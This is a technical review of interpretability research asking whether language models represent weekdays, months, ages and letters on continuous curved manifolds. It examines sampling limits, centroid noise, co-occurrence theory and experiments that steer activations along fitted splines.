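A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires the researcher to know the shape's reach in advance. Suppose instead that the model has seven separate states and no arcs between them. The theorem also applies to a shape made of seven isolated points. Its reach is half the distance between neighbours, about 0.434, and the spacing condition holds automatically because every point of the shape is a sample. The theorem then allows any ball radius up to 0.336. Balls that small don't touch, so the result is seven separate pieces. The same data can therefore give either a loop or seven points, depending on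 which shape the researcher assumes.

Adding the seventh harmonic shows how much the assumption about reach matters. With $A = 0.1$ out of the plane, the curve bends so tightly at the midpoints that its reach is at most 0.2. Meeting the condition would take more than forty samples, and a researcher couldn't tell from the seven days that more were needed.

Later work extends the theorem without removing this requirement. *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy* (Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues, 2022) treats sample density and noise separately and gives the best possible limits for both. Wang and Wang (2018) note that the original result covers smooth shapes without a boundary. It therefore applies to closed rings but not directly to an open curve with two end points, such as the one for letters.

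### Errors in the averages

All of these calculations assume that the true curve passes exactly through each centroid. In practice, each centroid is an average of $n$ activations. If the activations scatter independently around the true centre at a typical distance $s$, their average is off by about $s/\sqrt{n}$, and an interpolating spline has the same error at that point.

In the data from Wurgaft and colleagues, $n$ is seven for weekdays and months and about ten for ages. Measurements by Gupta and colleagues on web text give a rough sense of the noise. Their activations for one weekday scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and by 0.23 after they removed the shifts that context causes in all seven days alike. With a scatter of 0.23, an average of seven activations would be off by about 0.09 of the radius, some forty times the spline's error on a perfect circle. Activations from arithmetic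 questions with nearly identical wording probably scatter less than those from web text, but on a truly circular ring the noise could easily matter more than the choice of interpolation method.

The spline doesn't magnify these errors at the midpoints. On the weekday ring, independent errors of equal size in the seven centroids produce an error 0.87 times as large halfway between two days. Noise distorts the curve more where neighbouring centroids are close together, as with ages. If each centroid's error is as large as the true distance between neighbours, the measured distance between them grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+2} \approx 1.7$. The noise also adds false turns to the curve, because the spline passes through the measured centroids.

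*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses 99 prompts for ages and 199 for years, with a single sentence template for each, so each value has one activation rather than an average. Using one template prevents differences in wording from rearranging the values, but one activation per value can't show how far the position would move with a different sentence. The paper's dataset for days has 420 prompts, or 60 per day, because the time of day also varies.

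Adding prompts reduces random error only if the new prompts differ from the existing ones. The 49 weekday questions from Wurgaft and colleagues already include every combination of seven starting days and seven increments, so the average for each answer is well balanced, with every starting day and every increment included once. The months are less balanced. Each answer's average includes only the seven months before it as starting months, so December's includes May to November and January's includes June to December. Because neighbouring averages share six of their seven starting months, any trace of the starting month in the activations changes gradually from one average to the next. This could make the ring look smoother than the answers alone would, and repeating the same questions wouldn't correct it.

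A penalised fit such as Modell's probe can smooth out some of this noise. Modell has 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and fits the curve to half of them, or roughly 200 works per year. With that many works at neighbouring dates, the data provide evidence about whether a bend is real. With only seven weekdays, a penalty can still smooth a noisy centroid, but it also sets the seventh harmonic to zero by assumption.

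### Why leaving out Wednesday doesn't test the arcs

A natural way to check a fitted curve is to leave out one value and predict it from the rest. For the ring, a researcher would fit the spline to the other six days, evaluate it at Wednesday's coordinate, and compare the result with Wednesday's centroid.

A poor prediction in this test doesn't show that the full curve is poor, because the test overstates the full curve's error even on a smooth ring. Removing Wednesday doubles the gap between samples there, and the spline's error grows roughly as the fourth power of the gap. On a perfect circle with equal spacing, the predicted Wednesday falls inside the circle by 0.045 of the radius, which is 22 times the error at an ordinary midpoint in the full fit.

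Predicting Wednesday accurately from the other six days doesn't establish the curve's shape between days either. The term $A(1-\cos 7\theta)v$ is zero at all seven days, so adding it to the true curve leaves the prediction, the measured centroid and the score unchanged, however large $A$ is. The same holds for any test that uses only activations at the seven days, however the researcher divides them.

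Kantamneni and Tegmark ran two tests of this kind on numbers. In the first, they fitted a line and a single wave of period 100 to the numbers from 0 to 99 that don't end in 3, then projected the held-out numbers into the same space. Each landed about where it should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. They describe this as evidence of continuity. In the second, they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and used it to replace activations for the other 20%. It still preserved the information needed for addition better than a PCA baseline, but it stopped working when they shuffled the numbers before fitting.

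These results show that the helix follows the order of the numbers and isn't just storing a hundred separate activations. But both tests use only whole numbers, so replacing the helix's period-10 wave with one of period 10/9 would change only the sign of its sine coefficient and leave every held-out prediction the same.

Held-out tests can still refute a proposed shape. *The Shape of Beliefs* fitted separate curves for the mean and standard deviation of series of numbers, then added them to predict the centroids for different combinations of the two. The predictions did not reproduce the surface measured from actual series.

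Some apparent tests of the arcs mostly compare one interpolation with another. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second spline to the model's average output probabilities. For weekdays, distances along this spline had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the activation curve. They calculated this after adding four interpolated points between each pair of days, which gave 84 interpolated points and seven measured ones, and they filled in both curves with the same kind of rule. The correlation for ages, 0.999, uses no added points, so it rests more directly on measured positions.

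*MAxBench* tests the arcs between centroids, which held-out values do not, by sampling points along a spline and decoding them. But it tests the model's response to the fitted arcs. If the model's own intermediate activations followed a different path, the benchmark would have no samples from it.

Held-out values are most informative when many real values lie between the points of a coarser fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model represents the number of characters in a line of text. Ten feature vectors, which are directions recovered from the model's activations, divide the curve into stretches. Interpolating between the two or three that are active at once closely reproduces the average activations for 150 counts, with slight kinks near the ten vectors. Most of the 150 counts lie between the points being joined, so they test those stretches, but they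 don't test the gap between adjacent counts such as 41 and 42.

### What more data can change

More prompts at the same concept values reduce random error in the centroids, and quadrupling the number of independent prompts halves it. They have no effect on aliasing, the fourth derivative, or the largest distance from the curve to a sample. For example, a million sentences about plain Mondays and Tuesdays would locate those two centroids almost perfectly but would not reduce the uncertainty about the midpoint between them.

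Samples at new values between the old ones, where such values exist, constrain the curve much more. Activations for 3.5, 4.5 and so on, if they belonged to the same curve as the whole numbers, would distinguish period 10 from period 10/9 and measure the missing period-2 sine directly. Waves of period 10 and 10/19 would still agree at every multiple of 0.5, so the ambiguity would move to faster waves. For a variable such as a date, researchers can keep reducing the gaps, and any fixed smooth curve will eventually meet both the spline bound and the topological condition. They still need an assumption about the curve's bending or reach to know when they have enough samples.

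The weekdays provide only seven points on the ring. Any further samples must come from inputs that include more than the name of a day, such as a clock time or uncertainty about which day it is. A researcher has to check the activations to see whether those inputs fall on the arcs between the days.

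## What could justify assuming that the curve is smooth between samples?

The best reason to expect a smooth curve comes from theories that attribute the shapes of feature manifolds to how often words appear near one another in text. These theories predict that low-frequency waves around a ring are stronger than high-frequency ones. But the prediction is about the words themselves, and it holds whether or not anything exists between them.

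### From word counts to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Simple embedding methods learn only from co-occurrence, the rate at which two words appear close together. If $P_{ij}$ is the co-occurrence probability of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, the quantity that matters is

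$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

This is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive when they appear together more often. Training finds vectors whose inner products approximate these values.

Now suppose that for the days of the week, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how many days apart $i$ and $j$ are, counting the shorter way round. Write $c_0$ to $c_3$ for its values at distances of zero to three days. Each row of the seven-by-seven matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant:

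$$M = \begin{pmatrix} c_0&c_1&c_2&c_3&c_3&c_2&c_1\\ c_1&c_0&c_1&c_2&c_3&c_3&c_2\\ c_2&c_1&c_0&c_1&c_2&c_3&c_3\\ \vdots&&&&&&\vdots \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiply this matrix by a wave whose value on day $j$ is $\cos(2\pi kj/7)$. The days $r$ before and $r$ after $j$ contribute

$$c_r\left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(j-r)}{7}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(j+r)}{7}\right] = 2c_r\cos\tfrac{2\pi kr}{7}\,\cos\tfrac{2\pi kj}{7}$$

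so the result is the same wave, multiplied by

$$\lambda_k = c_0+2c_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}+2c_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{7}+2c_3\cos\tfrac{6\pi k}{7}$$

The same holds for sines. The principal components of the seven vectors are therefore harmonics 1, 2 and 3, the most that seven points can distinguish. Each harmonic traces a circle in its own plane, with radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/7}$. Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for any number of evenly spaced words.

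### How quickly the harmonics shrink

In harmonic 3, neighbouring days have nearly opposite values. If neighbouring days are very similar in $M$, their contributions almost cancel, so $\lambda_3$ is small. A similarity that changes slowly from day to day therefore suppresses the fast waves.

The table compares two patterns of similarity between days. In the first, similarity stays high for neighbouring days and then falls. In the second, it halves with each extra day, counting every route around the week.

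| | Rounded | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity at 0, 1, 2 and 3 days | 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.016, 0.520, 0.283, 0.189 |
| $\lambda_1,\ \lambda_2,\ \lambda_3$ | 1.639, 0.048, 0.013 | 1.197, 0.509, 0.349 |
| Radius of harmonics 2 and 3, relative to harmonic 1 | 0.17, 0.09 | 0.65, 0.54 |
| Share of the variance in harmonic 1 | 96% | 58% |

The rounded pattern gives almost a perfect circle, which a spline fits well. If the model's curve contained only these three harmonics, the cubic spline would miss each midpoint by about 4% of the first circle's radius with the rounded pattern and by 27% with the halving pattern.

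The second pattern may be the more realistic one. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential like this describes how co-occurrence between months in English Wikipedia falls with the interval between them, though they didn't measure weekdays. Exponential decay keeps the fast waves fairly strong because it has a sharp point at distance zero. On a ring of seven, the second and third harmonics have at least 0.55 and 0.44 times the radius of the first, however slowly the exponential decays. So the theory predicts that the harmonics shrink, but perhaps not fast enough for accurate interpolation.

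### One matrix, several midpoints

The calculation uses only seven words and the similarities between them. It would give the same ring for seven arbitrary labels with the same co-occurrence counts, even if nothing lay between them. It explains why the points are in calendar order and look round, but it doesn't imply that anything lies on the arcs between them.

If there is something on the arcs, the matrix doesn't determine where. Suppose that the halving rule also applied to fractions of a day. The vector for the moment halfway between Monday and Tuesday would then lie at least

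$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\tfrac12}{1+\tfrac12}} \approx 0.58$$

from every weighted sum of the seven day vectors. The days themselves are only 0.77 from the centre of their ring, and every point on a spline is a weighted sum of the days, so the spline would miss by at least three quarters of the radius. If the curve instead contained only harmonics 1 to 3, the midpoint would be a weighted sum of the days. Both curves produce exactly the same seven-by-seven matrix.

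Perfect symmetry also does not rule out the seventh harmonic, which has the same value on all seven days. If this harmonic traces a small circle in its own plane, similarity still depends only on distance in time.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* builds on results from Karkada and colleagues to argue that concepts with smoothly varying values should lie along curved shapes. It includes the days of the week among these concepts, alongside temperature. Temperature does vary smoothly, but whether weekdays do is the point in dispute, and the step from separate words to a continuous curve is easy to overlook. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

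### Rings from ones and zeros

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) produced rings from data with no intermediate values. They converted passages of text into lists of ones and zeros that recorded which of 10,000 words each passage contained. A passage either contains "Monday" or it doesn't, so the input has no value for "between Monday and Tuesday". They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to fit these lists into 1,000 dimensions. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the autoencoder arranged the twelve month words in a circle. PCA applied directly to the lists gave the same circle, and the weekdays also formed a ring in a second collection of text.

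Whether the autoencoder formed a ring depended on how much it had to compress. Given twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, it formed a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it put features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Compression is a reason to expect low harmonics, because a network with too few dimensions keeps the strongest harmonics and drops the rest. But in this setting compression can only select among harmonics that differ at the sampled words, so it gives no reason to expect or rule out the seventh harmonic on a ring of seven.

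Some activations in this network point between two months. If a passage contained only the words "January" and "February", its activation would be the sum of their vectors. On an evenly spaced ring, this sum points midway between the two and its length is 1.93 times the ring's radius. It represents the presence of both words, not a date at the end of January.

Prieto and colleagues contrast these rings with value-coding features, where a linear readout recovers a real number. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. A probe fitted to some of the cities' vectors predicted the coordinates of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. This is a better reason to interpolate, since the network computes with positions and a new city could lie between the old ones. But it isn't a guarantee, because their other value-coding example, which adds whole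 numbers modulo 113, also forms circles even though no whole number lies between 5 and 6.

### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues reach smoothness from a different assumption. They suppose that for two nearby values of a concept, at distance $d$, the cosine similarity of their representations is $g(d^2)$, where $g$ is smooth and decreasing at zero. The representations have length 1, so the squared distance between them is

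$$2-2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A small step in the concept therefore always moves the representation by $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the size of the step. Adding up the steps along a path $\eta$ through the concept gives the length of the corresponding path $\gamma$ through activation space:

$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta)$$

If this held for a continuous week, the seven arcs would all have the same finite length.

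For embeddings of the 365 calendar dates, estimated distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. For years in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.99, but only after Modell and colleagues replaced the year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, because the model spread recent years further apart.

The exponential pattern breaks the assumption about $g$. Under it, the squared distance between representations grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^2$, so each time the steps are halved, the measured path becomes $\sqrt2$ times as long, and its length grows without limit. The two theories give different predictions for very short intervals, but seven weekdays provide no data at that scale. Dropping the high-frequency waves makes the length finite again. Modell and colleagues found that they usually had to project representations onto a few dimensions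 before simple distances fitted, and this projection may remove those waves before anyone measures the curve.

The theorem doesn't apply to seven separate names, because a continuous path can't move from one isolated point to another. *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022) gives a more general version of the theory, in which high-dimensional data reproduce the shape of a hidden variable. Photographs of a car taken every five degrees form a loop after PCA, and a photographer could fill any gap by taking pictures from the angles in between. Even with a continuous variable like this angle, concluding that the curve is smooth requires further assumptions.

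### The season behind the months

The strongest case for a continuous variable comes from an experiment by Karkada and colleagues. They removed all co-occurrence between months from their statistics, and the month vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

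Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden time of year $t$ that affects the whole vocabulary. Each word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is $P(i)\,(1+g(t-t_i))$, where $g$ is a bump that peaks at zero. Averaging over $t$ gives similarities that depend only on the gap between the words' peak times. This makes values between the months plausible, because a passage about melting snow could suggest a time that no month name picks out. But the derivation doesn't require such values, since averaging over twelve evenly spaced times instead of a continuous year also gives the months a circulant matrix.

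Karkada and colleagues also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 resulting vectors followed the predicted waves, which is much better evidence of smoothness than twelve months would be. However, these are fixed word vectors, and the researchers fitted the dates as a separate ring without testing whether they lie on the arcs between the month names.

Even a continuous variable can have an uneven representation. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations. Sampling one year per century would miss this pattern. The curve for years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily.

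### Eight states planted in ordinary text

Nobody can inspect the process that generated all the text about weekdays, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, built a hidden variable with exactly eight states. Each state had its own steering direction, unrelated to the others, and Jerpelea steered Gemma 2 2B along the current state's direction while it wrote ordinary-looking text. At every token the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text.

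The averages of the new model's activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order. But just after a move from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still carry traces of state 2. Because the previous state is always a neighbour, such traces alone would pull neighbouring averages together into a ring. Jerpelea therefore recomputed the averages using only tokens before the first change of state. The ring disappeared from the top two principal components, but a search of the other dimensions still found a circle. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. It had no such advantage in two control models, including one trained on text in which the state could jump to any other.

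This is good evidence that the order of a hidden process can shape a model's representation of its states. The evidence for a round curve is weaker. The fitted circle explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages, but the mean across all possible orders is always 2/7, or 29%. Jerpelea also ran no interventions to test whether the model uses the ring.

The process has no state between 3 and 4, so a point between them can't represent one. It could reflect a recent move from one state to the other, as in the trap, or represent a belief, such as equal odds on the two. The model does track such beliefs, since a linear readout of its activations predicted the ideal probabilities with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But with a linear readout, the simplest place for equal odds is on the chord between the two states, slightly inside the fitted curve. For real weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty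 between two days moves activations inward rather than along the arc.

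## What happens to a model's output when it is steered along the curve?

When researchers steer Llama 3.1 8B along the weekday curve at a late layer, its answer moves from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they steer it in a straight line between distant days, the answer tends to skip the days in between, and the model sometimes favours words that aren't days. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. This is good evidence that the curve is a better route than a straight line between distant values, but much weaker evidence about the points between neighbouring values, because at that layer almost any path between two neighbours would shift the output smoothly.

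### From output probabilities to a behaviour curve

All four tasks are addition questions. In the age task, for example, the model is given Alice's age and how many years older Bob is, and has to give Bob's age. Wurgaft and colleagues read and changed the activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last token, just before the model gives its answer. They chose a late layer so that the model would already have worked out the concept. On the weekday questions, Gupta and colleagues could recover the answer at this position with more than 80% accuracy only from about layer 18 onwards.

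The model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Wurgaft and colleagues added up the different spellings of each day, such as "Monday" and "monday", and put all the remaining probability into a class called "other". A weekday output then consists of eight numbers. To compare two outputs $p$ and $q$, they used the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt p-\sqrt q\rVert$$

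which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no possible answer. Once each probability is replaced by its square root, this is ordinary distance divided by $\sqrt2$.

Wurgaft and colleagues then averaged the outputs by correct answer, as they had done with the activations. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the seven average outputs also form a ring in calendar order. The behaviour curve is a periodic spline through these averages. Because probabilities add up to 1, their square roots lie on a sphere. They fitted the spline in a flat space that touches the sphere and then mapped it back to the sphere, so every point on the curve is a valid set of probabilities.

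### Fifty steps between two values

For each pair of values, they steered from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, using the same 16 randomly chosen questions each time. They tested all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and 50 random pairs for each of the other tasks.

Steering along the curve moved the probability steadily through adjacent values in all four tasks. Steering in a straight line produced "teleportation", in which the probability jumps between values that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of the path, unrelated tokens sometimes had a higher combined probability than any single value of the concept. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes the weekday case, where straight-line steering makes the model predict tokens that aren't days.

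To measure how natural a path's outputs are, Wurgaft and colleagues defined an energy. At each step they find the closest point on the behaviour curve and measure the Bhattacharyya distance to it, then add up the 50 results:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{50}\ \min_{q}\left[-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p^{(k)}_i\,q_i}\right]$$

Here $p^{(k)}$ is the output at step $k$, and $q$ ranges over the behaviour curve. The term in brackets equals $-\ln(1-d_H^2)$, so it is zero on the curve and grows with the Hellinger distance.

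| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, on-curve steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy, straight-line steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Correlation with distance along the behaviour curve: activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same: straight lines between activations | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Reverse test, $R^2$: optimised path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
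| Reverse test, $R^2$: straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On-curve steering had 2.6 to 3 times less energy than straight-line steering in every task.

For the longer sequences, the distance correlations are less informative than they look. The distance between two points along a chain is the sum of the steps between them, so two chains through the same 91 ages would correlate strongly even if their individual steps had unrelated lengths. Straight-line distances don't add up this way when the chain bends, which partly explains why they correlate so poorly for ages.

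### Working backwards from the output

The last two rows of the table come from a test that worked in the opposite direction, from outputs to activations. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the behaviour curve between two values and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search began from the straight line between the two centroids and could change 32 components of the activation. If the route through activation space didn't matter, the search could have ended at almost any activations that gave the right outputs.

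For weekdays, the optimised path followed the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The path could have departed from the curve, because a weekday output has only seven independent numbers and many different settings of the 32 components could produce the same output.

Much of the bend could still come from measured centroids. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the search has to find activations that produce mostly "Tuesday" or "Wednesday", and the activations at those centroids already do that. A path that bent towards the centroids and took any short route between them would also have a high $R^2$. The $R^2$ also counts distance only in the directions that account for 99% of the fitted path's variance, so departures from the curve in other directions don't lower it.

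### A sudden jump can have low energy

The energy measures how far each output is from the behaviour curve, regardless of the order of the outputs. A path that produced a natural "Monday" output for 25 steps and then switched to a natural "Thursday" output would have almost no energy, although it skipped two days. So would a path whose output stayed at Monday. The evidence that the output moves through the days in order comes from the probabilities along the paths. The energy adds only a measure of how much unnatural output each path produces.

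If natural outputs put all their probability on one day, an even split between Monday and Thursday would be roughly $-\ln\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.35$ from the behaviour curve. Three steps with this output would be enough to produce the average straight-line energy for weekdays, 0.93, and the other 47 steps could have perfectly natural outputs.

An even split between Monday and Tuesday is much closer to the behaviour curve than one between Monday and Thursday, because the curve runs from Monday to Tuesday. If the seven average outputs were pure days, equally spaced, the fitting procedure would give a midpoint with 48% on Monday, 48% on Tuesday and about 3% spread over the other five days. An exact even split is at most 0.016 from this idealised curve, about a twentieth of the distance for Monday and Thursday. But the midpoint comes from interpolation and none of the seven averages looks like it,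 so matching it can't show that the model produces such outputs naturally.

### Halfway between neighbouring days

Suppose that an activation is close enough to the output for the model to read each day's score directly from it. The score, or logit, for a day is then a fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. Along a straight line from Monday's centroid to Tuesday's, the difference between the two logits changes at a constant rate. If Tuesday's lead over Monday goes from $-D$ to $D$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and only these two answers are possible, Tuesday's probability is

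$$p_{\text{Tue}}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D(2t-1)}}$$

With $D = 3$, this gives 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95% at the start, the quarter-points and the end. The change is smooth, and the two days are equally likely at the midpoint. The derivation uses only the two endpoints, so it would work just as well for two unrelated words. A smooth change with an even split in the middle therefore doesn't require the model to represent any point between Monday and Tuesday.

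This argument about how softmax works simplifies the real model, which still runs several layers after the intervention. But Gupta and colleagues also describe the mapping from such late layers to the logits as relatively direct, and point out that Wurgaft and colleagues matched distances where this mapping is closest to uniform. When steering starts at an early layer instead, the output changes in steps.

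The same simple model can reproduce the failures of straight-line steering. In a made-up example, each centroid gives its own day a logit of 10 and gives days one, two and three steps away logits of 5, 2 and 0, while one unrelated word always has a logit of 6. At a centroid, the correct day gets 97% of the probability and the unrelated word 2%. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, those two days have logits of 5, while Tuesday and Wednesday have 3.5. The unrelated word is now the most likely answer at 51%, while Monday and Thursday get 19% each and the days between them only 4% each.

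This happens because averaging two sets of logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the two output distributions and rescaling it to add up to 1. A word with a modest probability at both ends can therefore become more likely than a day that is almost certain at one end and almost impossible at the other. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) studies vectors that softmax turns into probabilities, and argues that a flat geometry, in which straight lines are the natural paths, can't capture their meaning.

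In the same example, steering halfway from Monday to Tuesday gives 44% to each day and 10% to the unrelated word. Three straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, would therefore move the answer through the days in order without any curved arcs. Comparing on-curve steering with these segments would separate the effect of the arcs from the effect of passing through more centroids. Wurgaft and colleagues compare on-curve steering only with a single straight line between the endpoints.

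The results are also averages over pairs, with no separate figures for neighbouring values. Of the 42 weekday pairs, 14 are neighbours, and in the other 28 the curve passes through at least one other day's centroid. Two random ages are typically about 31 years apart, so the curve between them passes through some 30 measured centroids in 50 steps. The 50 random age pairs probably include only about one pair of neighbours. The large energy difference for ages, 5.21 against 13.49, is therefore mostly a comparison between a path with many measured points and a path with two.

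The letter task shows that output can move smoothly between neighbours even when nothing lies between them, since there is no letter between M and N. Another experiment shows this more strongly, because its neighbours were just words that the experimenters had placed side by side. They assigned arbitrary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the positions of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk over it. The model's activations came to reflect the grid. Steering along a surface fitted through the 25 centroids moved the output smoothly through neighbouring positions, and could change the row while keeping the column fixed, or the reverse.

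Wurgaft and colleagues also grouped weekday activations by the size of the number added and found several rings with different degrees of uncertainty. They extended the method to a video model of a car on a hill, where the car's position is continuous, unlike the day of the week.

### Replacing 64 components or the whole activation

Some of the energy difference could also come from the replacement rules, since on-curve steering changed only 64 principal components and straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. The effect probably depends on the task. Wurgaft and colleagues describe computing the components from all the questions in each task, and there are only 49 questions for weekdays and 48 for letters. Forty-nine points can differ in at most 48 dimensions, so if no other prompts went into the PCA, the 64 components contain every difference between the weekday questions. Whatever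 on-curve steering left in place was then the same for all of them. The two replacement rules would therefore be equivalent for weekdays, and for letters by the same reasoning. They would be nearly equivalent for months, with 84 questions. The unequal replacement is most likely to have affected the comparison for ages, with 909 questions.

### Paths learned from outputs

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, a second group (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) compared the spline and the straight line using the same replacement rule and the same four kinds of question, again at layer 28 and the last token of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main aim was to test a method that uses a Geometry-Aware Generative Autoencoder (GAGA) to find paths without anyone labelling the prompts or specifying the order of the days.

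The method has two stages. First, an encoder $\varphi$, a small neural network, learns to turn each activation into a short vector, with seven numbers for weekdays. Oozeer and colleagues trained it so that the distance between two of these vectors matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs:

$$\lVert\varphi(h_i)-\varphi(h_j)\rVert \approx d_H(p_i,p_j)$$

Two activations that lead to the same output should therefore have nearly the same encoding, even if they are far apart. For weekdays, the training data was 1,029 activations, from the 49 questions in 21 wordings each. The researcher has to list the seven weekday tokens so that the outputs can be compared, but nobody has to label each prompt with a weekday.

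In the second stage, the method looks for the shortest path between two centroids, with length measured by changes in the encoding. It starts with a straight line of 50 steps and moves the interior points to minimise

$$L=\sum_k\sqrt{\lVert J(\pi_k)\,\Delta_k\rVert^2+\epsilon\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the $k$-th point on the path, $\Delta_k$ is the step to the next point, and the matrix $J$ gives the change in the encoding for a small change in the activation. The term with $\epsilon$ adds a small cost for every movement, which stops the path from wandering in directions that don't affect the encoding.

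A path can be short in Hellinger distance without passing through the days in order. The shortest path from a pure "Monday" output to a pure "Thursday" output mixes the two directly, without a detour through Tuesday. The learned path and the spline therefore serve different purposes, and they differ in how many intermediate values become the model's top answer along the way.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
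|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight line | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
| Energy, spline | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| Energy, GAGA | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |
| Intermediate values reached, spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| Intermediate values reached, GAGA | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

Oozeer and colleagues write the energy as an average along the path rather than a sum of 50 steps, so their energies aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

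When both the straight line and the spline replaced only 64 components, the spline's large advantage disappeared. Its energy was slightly lower than the straight line's for weekdays and letters and slightly higher for months and ages. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the earlier advantage came from the replacement rule.

The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because neither path steered the model well on the weekday task. The shape of the path can't make much difference when changing the components barely moves the output towards the target. A weekday was the model's top answer at only 4% of steps on the straight line and 5% on the spline. At the end of the path, the target day was the top answer for only 29% of pairs. Fifteen other encoders, restricted to the same 64 components, gave weekday energies between 0.0995 and 0.0997, about the same as the straight line and the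 spline in that comparison.

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the same number of components and did get orderly movement through the days. The extra wordings may explain this result. With 1,029 activations, the first 64 components no longer have to contain every difference between prompts, and some may reflect the wording instead of the day. Neither paper tests this explanation.

GAGA replaced the whole activation, so its results don't isolate the effect of the path either. It made the target the top answer at the end of 76% of weekday paths, but all three methods aim for the same centroids there, so the difference between them must come from how much of the activation they replace. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and suggest testing the straight line and the spline with full replacement. Until someone does, it isn't clear how much of GAGA's twelvefold reduction in weekday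 energy comes from its path.

They checked the learned encoder against an exact calculation. For weekdays, they differentiated through the model's remaining layers to compute how the output responds to each activation, then searched for the shortest paths again. The two sets of paths differed by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, and both had an energy of 0.0085. But both searches began from the same straight line, so the close agreement could also mean that neither moved far from it.

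For letters and ages, GAGA had the highest energy of the three methods. Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to the other two, the straight line and the spline, mostly failing to steer, which kept their outputs close to natural ones. If so, the low energies of those two methods partly reflect their failure to steer.

### Does the spline cross empty regions?

Oozeer and colleagues also report that the spline leaves the regions where activations are common. In their plots for Sunday to Wednesday, both the straight line and the spline leave the cloud of activations from the training questions. From July to September, the spline takes a wide arc through August's centroid, and they say it crosses low-density regions where the output becomes unnaturally spread out. In their plot from E to Z, it drifts further from the cloud.

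If this is right, it supports the suspicion that the arcs are mostly empty. The spline passes through every centroid, so it presumably leaves the cloud in the gaps between them. However, the evidence is only example paths drawn on two principal components, and it doesn't include density along the spline. The learned path that stays inside the cloud in these plots comes from another version of GAGA, which was trained on distances between activations and steered no better than the straight line.

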